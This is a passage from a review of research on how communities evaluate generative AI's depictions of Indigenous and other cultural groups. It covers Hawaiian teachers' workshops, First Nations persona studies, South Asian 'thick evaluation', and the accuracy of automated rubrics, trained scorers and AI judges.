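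In the second output, after the pineapple puzzle, a chatbot played Captain James Cook, the British navigator, and presented his voyages to Hawaiʻi as feats of navigation. ChatGPT summarized Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi as an initial welcome by islanders, growing tensions, and a visit that "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. The summary left out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief, Kalaniʻōpuʻu, and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. Checking the summary line by line would turn up little to correct, because the problem is what it omits.

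The third example was a pair of generated images, one of a "modern classroom in Hawaiʻi" and the other of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Pupils learn to make these stamps in art lessons. One group also generated a picture of a *hukilau*, a traditional way of fishing.

The researchers chose these examples with advice from local educators and considered the puzzle offensive before showing it to anyone. The reactions are therefore good evidence of what these teachers object to, but they cannot show how often chatbots produce such material.

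### Five kinds of misrepresentation

The most common complaint was factual errors. One teacher asked ChatGPT to organise *moʻolelo* (traditional stories) across the school year, and it confused a story about Māui finding the islands with one about him catching the sun. State standards require pupils to learn these stories. Others said that AI-written Hawaiian left out the ʻokina, which marks a consonant, or used phrases that nobody would put in a letter. Immersion teachers work entirely in Hawaiian, so they would have to correct such text before using it.

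Teachers also found the outputs **superficial**. One said AI tools covered the most famous examples, such as the song "Aloha ʻOe", but little else. Another had asked for images of Hawaiʻi and kept getting people in hula skirts. This was disappointing because teachers could use help localising lessons. Standardised tests from the mainland mention snow days and basements, which mean nothing to many of their pupils. A chatbot could replace these with familiar references, but teachers said it tended to use pineapples when *kalo* (taro) would mean more to the children.

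A third complaint was that AI gave **Western accounts of history**. A teacher described reading about American involvement in Hawaiʻi from the US government's point of view and asked where Queen Liliʻuokalani's perspective was. Another said AI had denied events that people in Hawaiʻi know happened.

The fourth was a **lack of diversity**. The children in the classroom images all looked Polynesian, although one teacher estimated that about 30 per cent of the pupils at their school were white. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the worry that AI erases Hawaiians, because if an image generator added white children, someone else might reasonably object that Hawaiians had become a minority in a picture of their own country.

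Teachers said that AI treated Hawaiian culture as something from the past. The system's "modern" classroom reminded one group of the 1980s. It first showed the *hukilau* as an old-fashioned line drawing, and produced a contemporary scene only after the group revised the prompt.

### Why teachers wanted to know who taught the author

Participants in the fourth workshop proposed a tool that would show who wrote a source, who taught the author, and who taught that teacher. One participant said a reader would ask about an author's *kumu* (teacher) because "you're always going back to who was their teacher", and would not trust the source otherwise.

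A citation lets readers check that a document exists and that the chatbot has reported it correctly, which is enough when a question has one right answer. But a Hawaiian proverb or *moʻolelo* may have several accepted interpretations, depending on who is passing it on, so there may be no master version to check against. The teachers needed to know whose interpretation they were reading and how that person had learned it, which a citation does not supply.

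Suppose a chatbot explains a proverb, linking to and accurately quoting two books that interpret it differently. One author learned the proverb from a respected teacher in the district it comes from, and the other worked out its meaning from a dictionary. The citations would look much the same, and both would pass a fact-check. A record of each author's teachers would give the reader a reason to prefer one.

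Being written in Hawaiian does not make a source reliable either. Teachers in the fourth workshop described Hawaiian-language newspapers that condemned surfing or claimed that *ʻohana* (family) was a made-up word. A tool that automatically treated Hawaiian-language sources as reliable would have accepted these newspapers.

Such a tool would be hard to build. A chatbot's links usually show which pages it retrieved for an answer, but little about the texts it was trained on. Some Hawaiian sources are not online at all. Someone would have to record the lineages, keep them up to date and decide who could add to them. The immersion teachers were already afraid to post their own materials online because hostile people might misuse them, so Zhao and colleagues say the community should keep control of any collection.

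The proposal would help readers judge a source, but lineage is an imperfect guide to whether an interpretation is sound. A well-taught author can make mistakes, and a strict system might exclude people whose families lost touch with their teachers through colonisation.

### Showing perspectives and flagging problems

Teachers in the first two workshops wanted a simple display of which perspectives an answer included and which it left out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a program could pick out the main topics, classify the position the text takes on each, and compare these positions with a stored collection. Finding missing perspectives is much harder because the list of possible perspectives is endless. The program could look for a perspective that the teacher named, but this would be least useful to teachers who did not know what was missing.

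The display could also make matters worse if it labelled a false account of Hawaiian history as the "Western perspective", because pupils might take that account for a legitimate alternative. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish between showing several viewpoints and correcting the historical suppression of one of them.

The third proposal was to put a bright warning beside doubtful passages and let pupils flag a passage and say what kind of bias they saw. Teachers were fairly confident that they could spot bad outputs but feared that pupils would believe whatever they read. They saw flagging partly as a way to teach critical thinking. This tool is the easiest of the three to program, but someone still has to decide what deserves a flag.

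Source checking seems to have attracted the most discussion. The researchers coded 22 instances of it in the workshops, compared with 14 for perspectives and three for flagging. These figures count remarks and sketches, so they don't show how many participants favored each idea.

Zhao and colleagues combined the proposals into a design for a browser extension that would work with several chatbots. A teacher could inspect a source's lineage, report a problem and read other people's reports. Less experienced users could pass doubtful outputs to someone with more cultural knowledge. The team did not build the extension, so nobody knows whether teachers would have time to use it or the experts would have time to respond.

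### Where the teachers disagreed

The teachers who saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle were all in the second workshop, which had only four members. Participants there also said they had never heard of an *ʻohe kāpala*, so they could not have noticed that the generated one was wrong. In the fourth workshop, a Native Hawaiian participant rejected the examples and predicted that many new teachers from the mainland would use them "without thinking twice".

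This suggests that differences in knowledge explain much of the disagreement. The study cannot confirm this because, to protect the teachers' anonymity, it identifies most speakers only by workshop. Readers cannot tell whether the people who accepted the puzzle were newcomers, or whether they knew about the plantations and still thought a sum about fruit was harmless. When people disagree, Zhao and colleagues would give more weight to the judgement of those with closer ties to the culture.

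Groups also disagreed about who should run an auditing tool. Participants in the fourth workshop favoured state education officials, such as those in the Office of Hawaiian Education. Those in the third wanted no government or political involvement, while those in the first were interested in leaving it to each school. A state office could presumably pay for maintenance and set a common standard, but it would belong to the same government urging schools to adopt AI. Letting each school run the tool would keep decisions local but might leave some schools with no cultural expert to consult. An independent body would need another source of money.

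Everyone who discussed these options worked in public schools. No elders or cultural practitioners from outside the schools took part, although a tool that recorded who taught whom would depend heavily on them. The workshops did not settle whether "community control" would mean control by teachers, by Hawaiian cultural authorities or by a state agency.

### Tools for local decisions

The teachers rarely talked about making OpenAI or Google improve their products. They wanted help with their own decisions, such as whether a lesson plan suited a class or whether to use AI at all. An audit can therefore succeed even if the company never hears about it. If a teacher replaces the pineapple puzzle with one about taro, the pupils still benefit.

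However, the fault remains in the chatbot, so every other school has to discover it for itself. Some teachers also felt they had to double-check every answer, which could cancel out the time AI was supposed to save them.

The design exercise may also have steered teachers towards local decisions. Its written instructions were to imagine a tool that a teacher would use to check for bias before using AI, which gave teachers little reason to propose a complaints procedure or a new contract with the developer. The workshops are therefore good evidence that teachers wanted practical help, but not that they didn't care whether companies fixed their models.

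After the workshops, Zhao and colleagues gave up on a general-purpose tool. They concluded that cultural knowledge depends on local relationships and passes between generations, and that standardising it in software could distort what the tool was meant to protect. They now argue that a team should first ask whether anyone can maintain a tool and whether it will bring the community lasting benefits.

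The case against a general tool is strongest for interpretation. Schools could share other parts of a tool, such as a check for missing ʻokina, which would work much the same way in any school. The team's conclusion is a judgement based on what the teachers said, not on a test of a general tool.

### The limits of the Oʻahu study

The teachers volunteered to attend after school, so they may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. They all came from two elementary schools on one island, and teachers at other levels or on other islands might have different concerns. The researchers did not hear from pupils. The teachers had only an hour to learn about auditing, discuss three kinds of output and design a tool. The outputs are now well over a year old, and current models may respond differently to the same prompts.

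Who did the research also matters. The two Native Hawaiian authors helped develop the workshop materials and could comment on the findings, as could a third author, a local former public school teacher. But outsiders ran the workshops and coded the transcripts, and they had only written notes for one workshop.

Coding turns conversation into categories, and an outsider can easily lose meaning in the process. Zhao and colleagues recognised that when the teachers talked about lineage, they meant something different from citations. A less careful team might have coded the two as the same and proposed a feature that chatbots already have. Even so, teachers might have spoken more freely to a Hawaiian researcher, who might also have heard other distinctions that the team missed.

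### Chatbots writing as First Nations people

*Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation* (McMaster, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when users tell AI tools to adopt the persona of an Australian First Nations person. The four researchers, who included First Nations people, studied their own reactions to the text the tools produced. They describe the instruction itself as problematic. The outputs were often superficial, generalised and culturally insensitive. They tended to merge Australia's many First Nations into a single identity and to draw on Western narratives instead of First Nations worldviews.

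The project began small, with a university seed grant for 2024–2025, according to UniSC's *Research impact spotlight*. At an earlier stage, *First Nation academics’ perspectives on misappropriating generative AI outputs* (Morrison, McMaster and colleagues, 2024) used texts from ChatGPT 4.0 and interviews with seven First Nations academics. The later article is a collaborative autoethnography, in which researchers use their own experiences as evidence. Each person records how they respond to something, and the group compares these responses and relates them to its members' cultures and histories.

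Autoethnography is useful for explaining why a text causes offence. A First Nations reader may notice that a generated speaker claims to belong to "Country" but names no people or place, and can explain what such a speaker would normally say. A crowdworker scoring the same text for fluency would miss this. One careful reading is enough to show that a problem exists, and other evaluators can then look for it.

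Evidence from a few community members cannot show how common a problem is, whether other First Nations people would agree, or whether one model is better than another. Sometimes the evidence comes from one person. *'This is not me or my community's beliefs'* (2026), a collaborative autoethnography about university study rather than AI, presents the story of one First Nations student, Tracey. Such an account can be accurate and valuable without representing other students.

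McMaster and colleagues may also have read the results more harshly because they already thought the persona instruction was problematic. A later study could mix AI-generated passages with passages by First Nations writers, remove the labels and ask First Nations readers to comment. If the readers still found the AI passages vaguer, this would be stronger evidence about the quality of the writing.

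Bennett, Liddelow-Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Settler-colonial Cis-hetero Hegemony*, asked ChatGPT about the purpose of life, then told it to "Indigenise" the answer, to "queer" it, and to do both. The Indigenised answer dealt with nature, community, ancestors and sharing knowledge. The queer answer was openly political and mentioned LGBTQ+ rights. Bennett and colleagues, reading from their own Indigenous, queer and Indigenous-queer positions, objected that the Indigenised answer ignored colonialism and self-determination.

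The comparison strengthens their case because it shows that ChatGPT could bring politics into an answer about life's purpose, so the subject does not explain why it left politics out of the Indigenised version. But the evidence comes from one question, and chatbots often give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating the test many times would show whether the contrast was typical.

*'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) describes a project that used surveys and yarning circles to ask Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about AI. Participants saw a picture of an imaginary "AI Elder" that could advise on cultural matters, and asked whom it would speak for and whom it would answer to. People trust Elders partly because of their relationships and responsibilities in a community, and an AI system has neither. Even a more convincing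 persona could recite accurate information and still have no standing to give advice.

The Oʻahu teachers' questions about lineage were also about the speaker's standing, so evaluators cannot answer them by scoring only the text. For a First Nations persona, evaluators would first have to ask whether the system should speak in that voice at all, and then how well it does so.

Studies of this kind are scarce. *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI* (2025) describes a systematic search that found no peer-reviewed work on generative AI and Indigenous communities in higher education. The researchers turned instead to seven key journals and to reports published outside journals.

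### The South Asian studies behind the method

The Oʻahu study builds on research that Rida Qadri and other Google researchers did in South Asia. The two main studies involved people from national, religious, regional and caste groups, some of them marginalised. Neither study concerned Indigenous communities as such or dealt with a people's right to decide through its own institutions. Their methods are useful for Indigenous evaluations, but their findings about images cannot replace evidence from Indigenous peoples.

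For the first study, published in 2023 as *AI's Regimes of Representation*, the researchers recruited 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. Each person attended two 90-minute focus groups. Between the two, participants suggested prompts and cultural subjects, which the team used to compile 120 prompts for four image generators, including Google's own. In the second focus group, each participant reviewed images from four or five prompts and said what the models had got right and wrong.

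Participants identified three kinds of failure. Sometimes the models did not recognise the subject. A prompt for Heer Ranjha, a Punjabi love story, produced a lone man who looked like a north Indian monarch. Sometimes the models defaulted to a dominant culture, as when a prompt about Bangladesh's Liberation War produced soldiers who looked Indian. They also repeated stereotypes, such as showing dusty streets instead of Peshawar's markets and old buildings.

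One comment did concern Indigenous people. A participant from India said that the images made Adivasi communities look dirty, although their villages and homes are clean and beautiful even where people are poor. The researchers do not identify this participant as Adivasi, so the comment can help guide an evaluation with Adivasi people but cannot replace it.

Participants noticed different problems depending on their caste and country. A Dalit academic, from a group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, described in detail how the images reduced Dalit life to dirt and hardship. When the prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, she saw upper-caste customs. Participants from other castes did not identify these problems. Those from Pakistan and Bangladesh noticed much more than those from India that the models used India as the default for the whole region. An all-Indian panel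 could have missed this.

Qadri and her co-authors called their study "community-centered rather than participatory" because the researchers chose which images to show. They also required participants to speak English and recruited many academics, so the group probably leaned towards wealthier city-dwellers.

### Thin and thick evaluations

In a 2025 study, Qadri and colleagues called this approach "thick evaluation", after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz later developed. A thin description of a wink records that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains whether it was a secret signal, a flirtation or a parody of someone else's wink. Similarly, a thin evaluation of an image covers the visible objects, and a thick evaluation covers what the scene means to people who know the culture.

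The study had 11 participants each from Sri Lanka and Pakistan and 15 from India. Participants first commented alone on images made from their own prompts. They then discussed the images in a workshop of about four hours and tried to improve them by changing the prompts. The researchers drew five dimensions of representation from these discussions. The last column of the table applies the same dimensions to what the Oʻahu teachers saw.

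| Dimension | What people ask | South Asian example | Oʻahu example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a particular thing match the real one? | Models could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower | ChatGPT confused two stories about Māui |
| Missingness | Has it left out something people would expect? | Images of Sri Lanka had no beaches | The summary about Cook omitted disease and the attempted kidnapping |
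| Specificity | Does it fit this group in particular? | Saris looked generically north Indian | AI tools knew "Aloha ʻOe" but few less famous examples |
| Coherence | Do the parts belong together? | People went boating at a Sikh temple | A "modern" classroom looked like one from the 1980s |
| Connotation | What does it imply? | Beards on every man suggested a Western stereotype of Pakistanis | Pineapples recalled the plantations |

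Qadri and colleagues still see a use for thin evaluation. There is only one Lotus Tower, for example, so a program or an outsider with a photograph could check a picture of it. They argue that the other dimensions depend increasingly on social knowledge, and that developers are wrong to use simple measures for all of them. They leave testing which method works best for each dimension to later research.

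Discussion among participants was part of the evaluation. In Pakistan, some participants wanted images to look more modern, while others defended traditional dress as more representative. One suggested that a set of four images could include one woman from a modern setting. The same solution might work for the Hawaiian classroom, where no single image could satisfy everybody. Another participant asked whether AI should remove the electricity poles from images of their city to make it look better. Some participants from different parts of Pakistan also learned from each other how differently they celebrated the festival of Nauroz.

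In a group discussion, a confident speaker can sway the others and a junior colleague may keep quiet. Qadri and colleagues partly guarded against this by collecting individual comments before the workshop. The teachers on Oʻahu discussed the outputs together and completed a survey only at the end, so it is harder to know what each would have said alone.

The similarities between the Oʻahu and South Asian findings are also weaker confirmation than they appear. Zhao and colleagues cite the earlier South Asian work, and their coding scheme includes four of its five dimensions: incorrectness, specificity, coherence and connotations. They let themes emerge from the workshops, but they evidently knew these categories, and researchers who start with similar categories tend to produce similar lists. The demand for a teacher's lineage is more clearly a local finding, because nothing in the South Asian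 list would have prompted it.

In *Back to the Communities* (2025), other researchers extended the workshop approach, again without a specifically Indigenous group. Thirty-four people from varied backgrounds discussed how to judge the cultural sensitivity of generated images, using a history book and a fantasy novel as test cases. A picture that suits the novel might mislead readers of the history book. Similarly, an invented pattern on an *ʻohe kāpala* would be an error in an art lesson but might be acceptable in a fantasy novel, though some Hawaiians could object there too.

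In the workshops behind *Beyond Bias* (2026), participants made images as well as judging them. One worked from her own embroidery, and others adapted the style of Mughal miniature paintings to show women protesting in New Delhi or riding bicycles. Making images lets people show what a better image would look like, which can be easier than explaining what is wrong with a bad one, but it gives the system's developer less quantitative data.

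Thick evaluation is slow because it requires local partners, hours of discussion and people willing to interpret the results. Qadri and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply outside the groups they studied. Some participants knew an image was wrong because of its "energy" or its "vibe" but could not explain their judgement, even to the researchers in front of them. Developers who want to test thousands of outputs will be tempted to write down a community's criteria and have a program apply them, which would require putting such judgements into words.

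## Can a community's judgement be turned into an automatic test?

Researchers can try to automate a community's judgement by writing its criteria as a checklist that a program applies. They can also train a program to imitate the community's ratings, so people don't have to explain a picture's "vibe". Two teams published studies of these approaches in 2026, and a third tested whether off-the-shelf AI models could stand in for raters from five African communities. No Indigenous nation took part in any of the studies through its own institutions. The studies show how the methods work, but not whether those methods would suit an iwi or a Tribal Nation.

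### Why developers want automation

Developers release new models every few months and adjust them between releases, so a panel's verdict on one version may not hold for the next. Suppose a company wants to check five models every three months, using 300 images from each. One community would have to look at 6,000 images a year, and the members who can tell a well-drawn ceremonial drum from a bad one may be few and busy. An automatic judge could score the images overnight. It could also run inside a product and reject bad images before users saw them.

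Companies that serve the whole world would have to repeat this process for thousands of communities. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) say that neither their workshops nor similar methods could work on that scale.

The usual shortcut is to use a general-purpose model as the judge, which scores the output according to a developer's instructions. This is cheap but partly circular. The judge and the model under test probably learned from similar data, so if that data contained little about a people, both may make the same mistakes. Judges also have biases unrelated to culture. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites evidence that a judge's choice between two answers can depend on which comes first.

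### Separating the definition from the tool

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators should learn from social scientists, who have long measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. Their framework adapts one that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) set out an earlier version in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*.

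The process starts with systematisation, which turns a vague idea into an explicit definition tied to observable features. To measure text that demeans a social group, for instance, evaluators might list patterns such as comparing the group to animals, objects or diseases. Operationalisation then turns the definition into a tool, such as instructions for human raters and a rule for adding up their counts. Application means running the tool on a sample of outputs. Evaluators must also check that the tool measures what it is meant to measure, and repeat that check in each new setting.

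Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a tool for measuring it. Two popular tests for stereotypes gave crowdworkers only a loose definition, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype. When a definition exists only in code and scoring rules, people who can't read those have little chance to object to it. A written definition lets them take part in the debate. People with disabilities might point out, for example, that a list of demeaning patterns should include calling them "inspirational".

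For the pineapple puzzle, Oʻahu teachers could define the problem as lessons that use plantation crops as cheerful local colour. Engineers could then build a tool to find such lessons and run it on 10,000 maths puzzles without asking the teachers to read them all.

This division of labour leaves the developer in control of the tool, and some choices that look technical are value judgements. If the scoring rule just adds up faults, a misspelt name counts as much as a desecrated burial ground. Wallach and colleagues accept that outsiders find it hard to take part in building the tool. A community that supplied only the definition would therefore need someone it trusted to check how the engineers had applied that definition.

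### Rubrics from workshops in Britain and India

Johnson and colleagues tried the framework with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Participants were included for their individual experience and were not presented as representing their communities. For each community, researchers who belonged to it helped choose two objects. The UK group discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The Tamil Nadu group discussed *pallanguzhi*, a board game, and the *mridangam*, a drum. The Kerala group discussed the white and gold *Kasavu* saree and the *chundan vallam*, a long racing boat.

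In one-hour online workshops, participants considered a mix of AI-generated images and real photographs, with spoken descriptions for those who needed them. They said whether each picture could be shown to the public as an example of the object, and why. They then listed the features that mattered most.

The researchers turned these comments into rubrics of roughly five to ten yes-or-no criteria, and an image passed only if it met every criterion. For instance, a guide cane had to be a long stick with white sections and a tip, and could not have a crooked handle or candy-cane stripes. Participants wanted the cane to look usable by a blind person and not be confused with a walking stick, which they associated with sighted people.

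Some criteria recorded preferences rather than facts. Braille notetakers can have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but participants wanted pictures to show the braille kind, partly because it fitted their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. A model with complete information about the device could still show the version its users didn't prefer.

Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the saree was close to the community's. The one for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person, and the one for the mridangam left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. The researchers suggest that developers first show communities a model-written rubric as a quick check, then do the slower work if people find serious mistakes.

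To make the rubrics, the researchers dropped any criterion that participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape. Dropping that criterion seems harmless, but the same rule could discard an objection that only a minority can make. In the South Asian study, for example, it was a Dalit academic who spotted upper-caste customs in a picture of a Dalit family. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They also describe their method as consultation, because participants did not own or control the rubrics.

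When researchers applied the rubrics by hand to the workshop images, the results matched the majority view for over 80 per cent of them. This is a weak check, because the same opinions had shaped the rubrics. Participants also disagreed with one another on a third of the images, so there was not always a clear view to match.

### How well a model applied the rubrics

The researchers then used GPT-4o as the judge. They generated 50 new images of each object with five image models, and compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of the researcher who had led the relevant workshops. GPT-4o and the researcher agreed on 78 to 88 per cent of images, depending on the object.

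These figures make the judge look better than it is, because most of the images were bad. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how often a program that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher.

| Object | Images the researcher accepted | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
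| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% |

A program that rejected every picture would have done as well as GPT-4o or better on five of the six objects, even though it could never recognise a good one. GPT-4o recognised only 22 per cent of the good pictures of pallanguzhi boards, and it accepted 17 per cent of the pictures of racing boats, although the researcher had accepted none.

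GPT-4o judged some criteria well and others very badly. It agreed with the researcher 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 43 per cent of the time on the shape of a boat's stern and 39 per cent on whether braille dots formed a valid pattern. It also did badly at identifying what a drumhead was made of, which people find hard to tell from a picture too. Many of the criteria it did worst on were highly important to participants.

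GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers did not tune it for the task. A newer model might well judge better with the same rubrics. The rubrics are also useful without an automatic judge because they identify what is wrong with an image. A researcher who applied them by hand found that one image generator mainly spoiled the mridangam by adding odd decoration, while the others left out its black membrane.

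### Training a scorer on a community's ratings

A checklist suits an object with recognisable parts, but it is harder to write one that tests whether a picture of a classroom treats blind pupils with respect. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), by a team mainly from Microsoft Research, describes a way to automate such judgements without first putting them into words.

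The team worked with three disability organisations. Two are in Kenya, one representing people with vision impairments and the other people of short stature. The third represents little people in the United States. In earlier work, each had built a library of 400 real photographs showing how its members wanted to be seen, with a written description of each photograph. The library took the place of a written definition. The Kenyan blindness organisation wanted pictures of pupils with their hands properly placed on braille devices, studying alongside sighted classmates. It could accept a badly drawn device if the rest of the scene was right.

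The team gave 100 descriptions from each library to three image generators, which produced 300 images per organisation. A lead from each organisation, who had consulted members while building the library, rated the images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The team had first asked leads to pick the better of two images, but the leads struggled to say whether a picture that made a disabled adult look childish was worse than one that left out the disability. They also found it hard to rate different aspects of an image separately, so the team used a single overall rating.

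Each organisation then got its own scorer, which is a function:

φ(x, p) = s

Here x is an image, p is the prompt that describes it, and s is the predicted rating from 1 to 5. Training adjusts φ so that its predictions are, on average, as close as possible to the lead's ratings. The team started with Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model that processes images and text, and trained a separate copy for each organisation. A single scorer would have blurred the differences between the organisations.

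### Quadratic weighted kappa

The researchers needed a way to measure how closely a scorer matched a lead. Counting exact matches would treat a prediction of 4 for an image the lead rated 5 as no better than a prediction of 1. One of their measures, quadratic weighted kappa, squares the gap between the two ratings, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. It also allows for chance:

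kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every rating the lead gave with every rating the scorer gave, regardless of image. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative number means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose a lead rates four images and three invented scorers try to predict the ratings.

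| | Lead | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Image 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Average squared gap | | 0.5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Expected by chance | | 3.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Kappa | | 0.86 | −0.60 | 0 |

Scorers A and B each get two images exactly right. A's mistakes are small, so its kappa is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.86. B confuses the best image with the worst, and its kappa is below zero. C gives every image a 3 and has a kappa of exactly zero, although it is never more than two points off. In the rubrics study, a program that rejected every picture would also have earned no credit under a measure that corrects for chance.

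### How the Community Scorers performed

The researchers tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new images per organisation, made from the team's own prompts and rated by the same leads. Most standard metrics don't use a five-point scale, so the main comparison used Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two judges put pairs of images in the same order. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.50 means they agree on 75 of every 100 pairs and a tau of 0.22 means they agree on 61, compared with about 50 if they were guessing.

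| Measure | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (tau) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| CAIRE (tau) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore (tau) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 before training (tau) | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer (tau) | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Community Scorer (kappa) | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

CLIPScore and LLaVAScore mainly measure whether an image matches its prompt, while CAIRE is meant to measure cultural relevance. The Community Scorers had the highest tau for all three organisations. They clearly beat the same model without training, which is strong evidence that training helped. Their lead over LLaVAScore is less certain because it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

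Even the best results leave plenty of room for error. When the lead for the Kenyan blindness organisation rated some images again six months later, the two sets of ratings had a kappa of 0.54. Agreement between the organisation's scorer and the lead was much lower, with a kappa of 0.24.

The team also tested the scorers as filters that kept only images with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. Untrained Phi-4 let through at least 95 per cent of the bad images. The trained scorers let through 20 to 50 per cent, depending on the organisation, while keeping 69 to 90 per cent of the good ones. This would noticeably improve what users saw, but many bad images would still get through.

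The scorers' performance levelled off at around 300 ratings. One organisation, unnamed in the paper, supplied fewer, and its scorer was unreliable. A community might stop halfway because its members were tired or had changed their minds. The resulting scorer would still give every image a number, but the developer couldn't tell from the number that the scorer was poor. A contract could require the developer to discard any scorer that failed a check against fresh human ratings.

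### AI judges and five African communities

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, tested automated judges that had not been trained on a community's ratings. They recruited 19 people from five communities: Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, Hausa in Nigeria, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. These participants had lived experience of the culture and were found through community networks and professional contacts. The researchers called them "culture representatives", but no community body had appointed them.

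Seven AI models wrote 199 short illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. The stories for Mozambique were in Portuguese and the others were in English. The representatives marked the words and parts of images that did or did not fit their culture, and gave each story a score from 0 to 100. Five AI judges, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories on the same scale.

Some mistakes were factual, such as a story that described *umxhentso*, a Xhosa dance, as a food. Others involved manners or language. A Xichangana participant said nobody would wear a hat to a hospital consultation, and another said the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. Another problem was that some stories contained nothing specific to the community, such as what one AmaXhosa participant called "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

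The judges' performance varied greatly by community. The correlations in the table show how closely the judges' scores rose and fell with the representatives' scores (1 is a perfect correlation). The next column shows whether the judges scored too high or too low overall, and the last shows how well the representatives agreed among themselves (1 is perfect agreement).

| Community | Representatives | Correlation, across five judges | Judges' average error, in points | Agreement among representatives |
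|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 | 0.63 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 | 0.60 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 | 0.63 |

The judges gave the Xichangana stories average scores between 60 and 70, while the representatives' average was 24.5. With a pass mark of 50, a typical story would have passed easily even though the people it depicted thought it was bad. A developer who had tested the judges only on Luo stories might have missed this and concluded that automation worked. The Xichangana correlation is less informative, because the representatives disliked nearly all the stories and their scores varied little.

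The AmaXhosa correlations were too weak to be statistically significant after correction. With only two representatives, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the judges' errors and how much to human scores that were too noisy to serve as a standard.

The researchers also ran a judge three times and compared the passages it picked out as culturally relevant. The runs agreed much better than the representatives did, with an overlap score of 0.78 compared with 0.42. But the judge's passages rarely matched the ones people had marked, partly because it tended to pick whole sentences where people marked short phrases. A judge can be consistently wrong, so getting the same answer from repeated runs is no evidence that a community would agree with it.

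Ochieng and colleagues recommend checking a judge against each community's ratings before relying on it, and keeping human review where they differ. Their judges were given no examples of good and bad stories from each community, and such examples might have improved the scores.

### Mixed evidence on smaller languages

Studies of language quality disagree about whether AI judges do worse in languages with little text online. In a test of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found that AI judges' scores correlated moderately with native speakers' on grammar (0.46), but not significantly on whether the language was correct Bashkir (0.16). On the latter, the judges ranked GPT-2, an old and much smaller model, above a Russian model that native speakers preferred.

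By contrast, *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found correlations of about 0.8 between AI and human panels, both for languages with a lot of data and for those with little. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), lists studies in which agreement was particularly poor for Bengali and Odia. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers, so an AI judge can be poor even for a widely spoken language. The review also lists a study that did not report how reliable its judge was.

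The direction of the error also varies. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) had native speakers of ten African languages mark answers from an AI tutor, and they mostly gave higher marks than the AI judge did. The AI judges in Ochieng and colleagues' study scored Xichangana stories far too high. A developer therefore can't correct for bias by adding or subtracting the same number of points everywhere.

Good results on grammar would not show that an automatic test can replace an Indigenous community's judgement. A judge able to spot a wrong verb ending may still miss that a story belongs to another family.

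### What would have to hold for an Indigenous people

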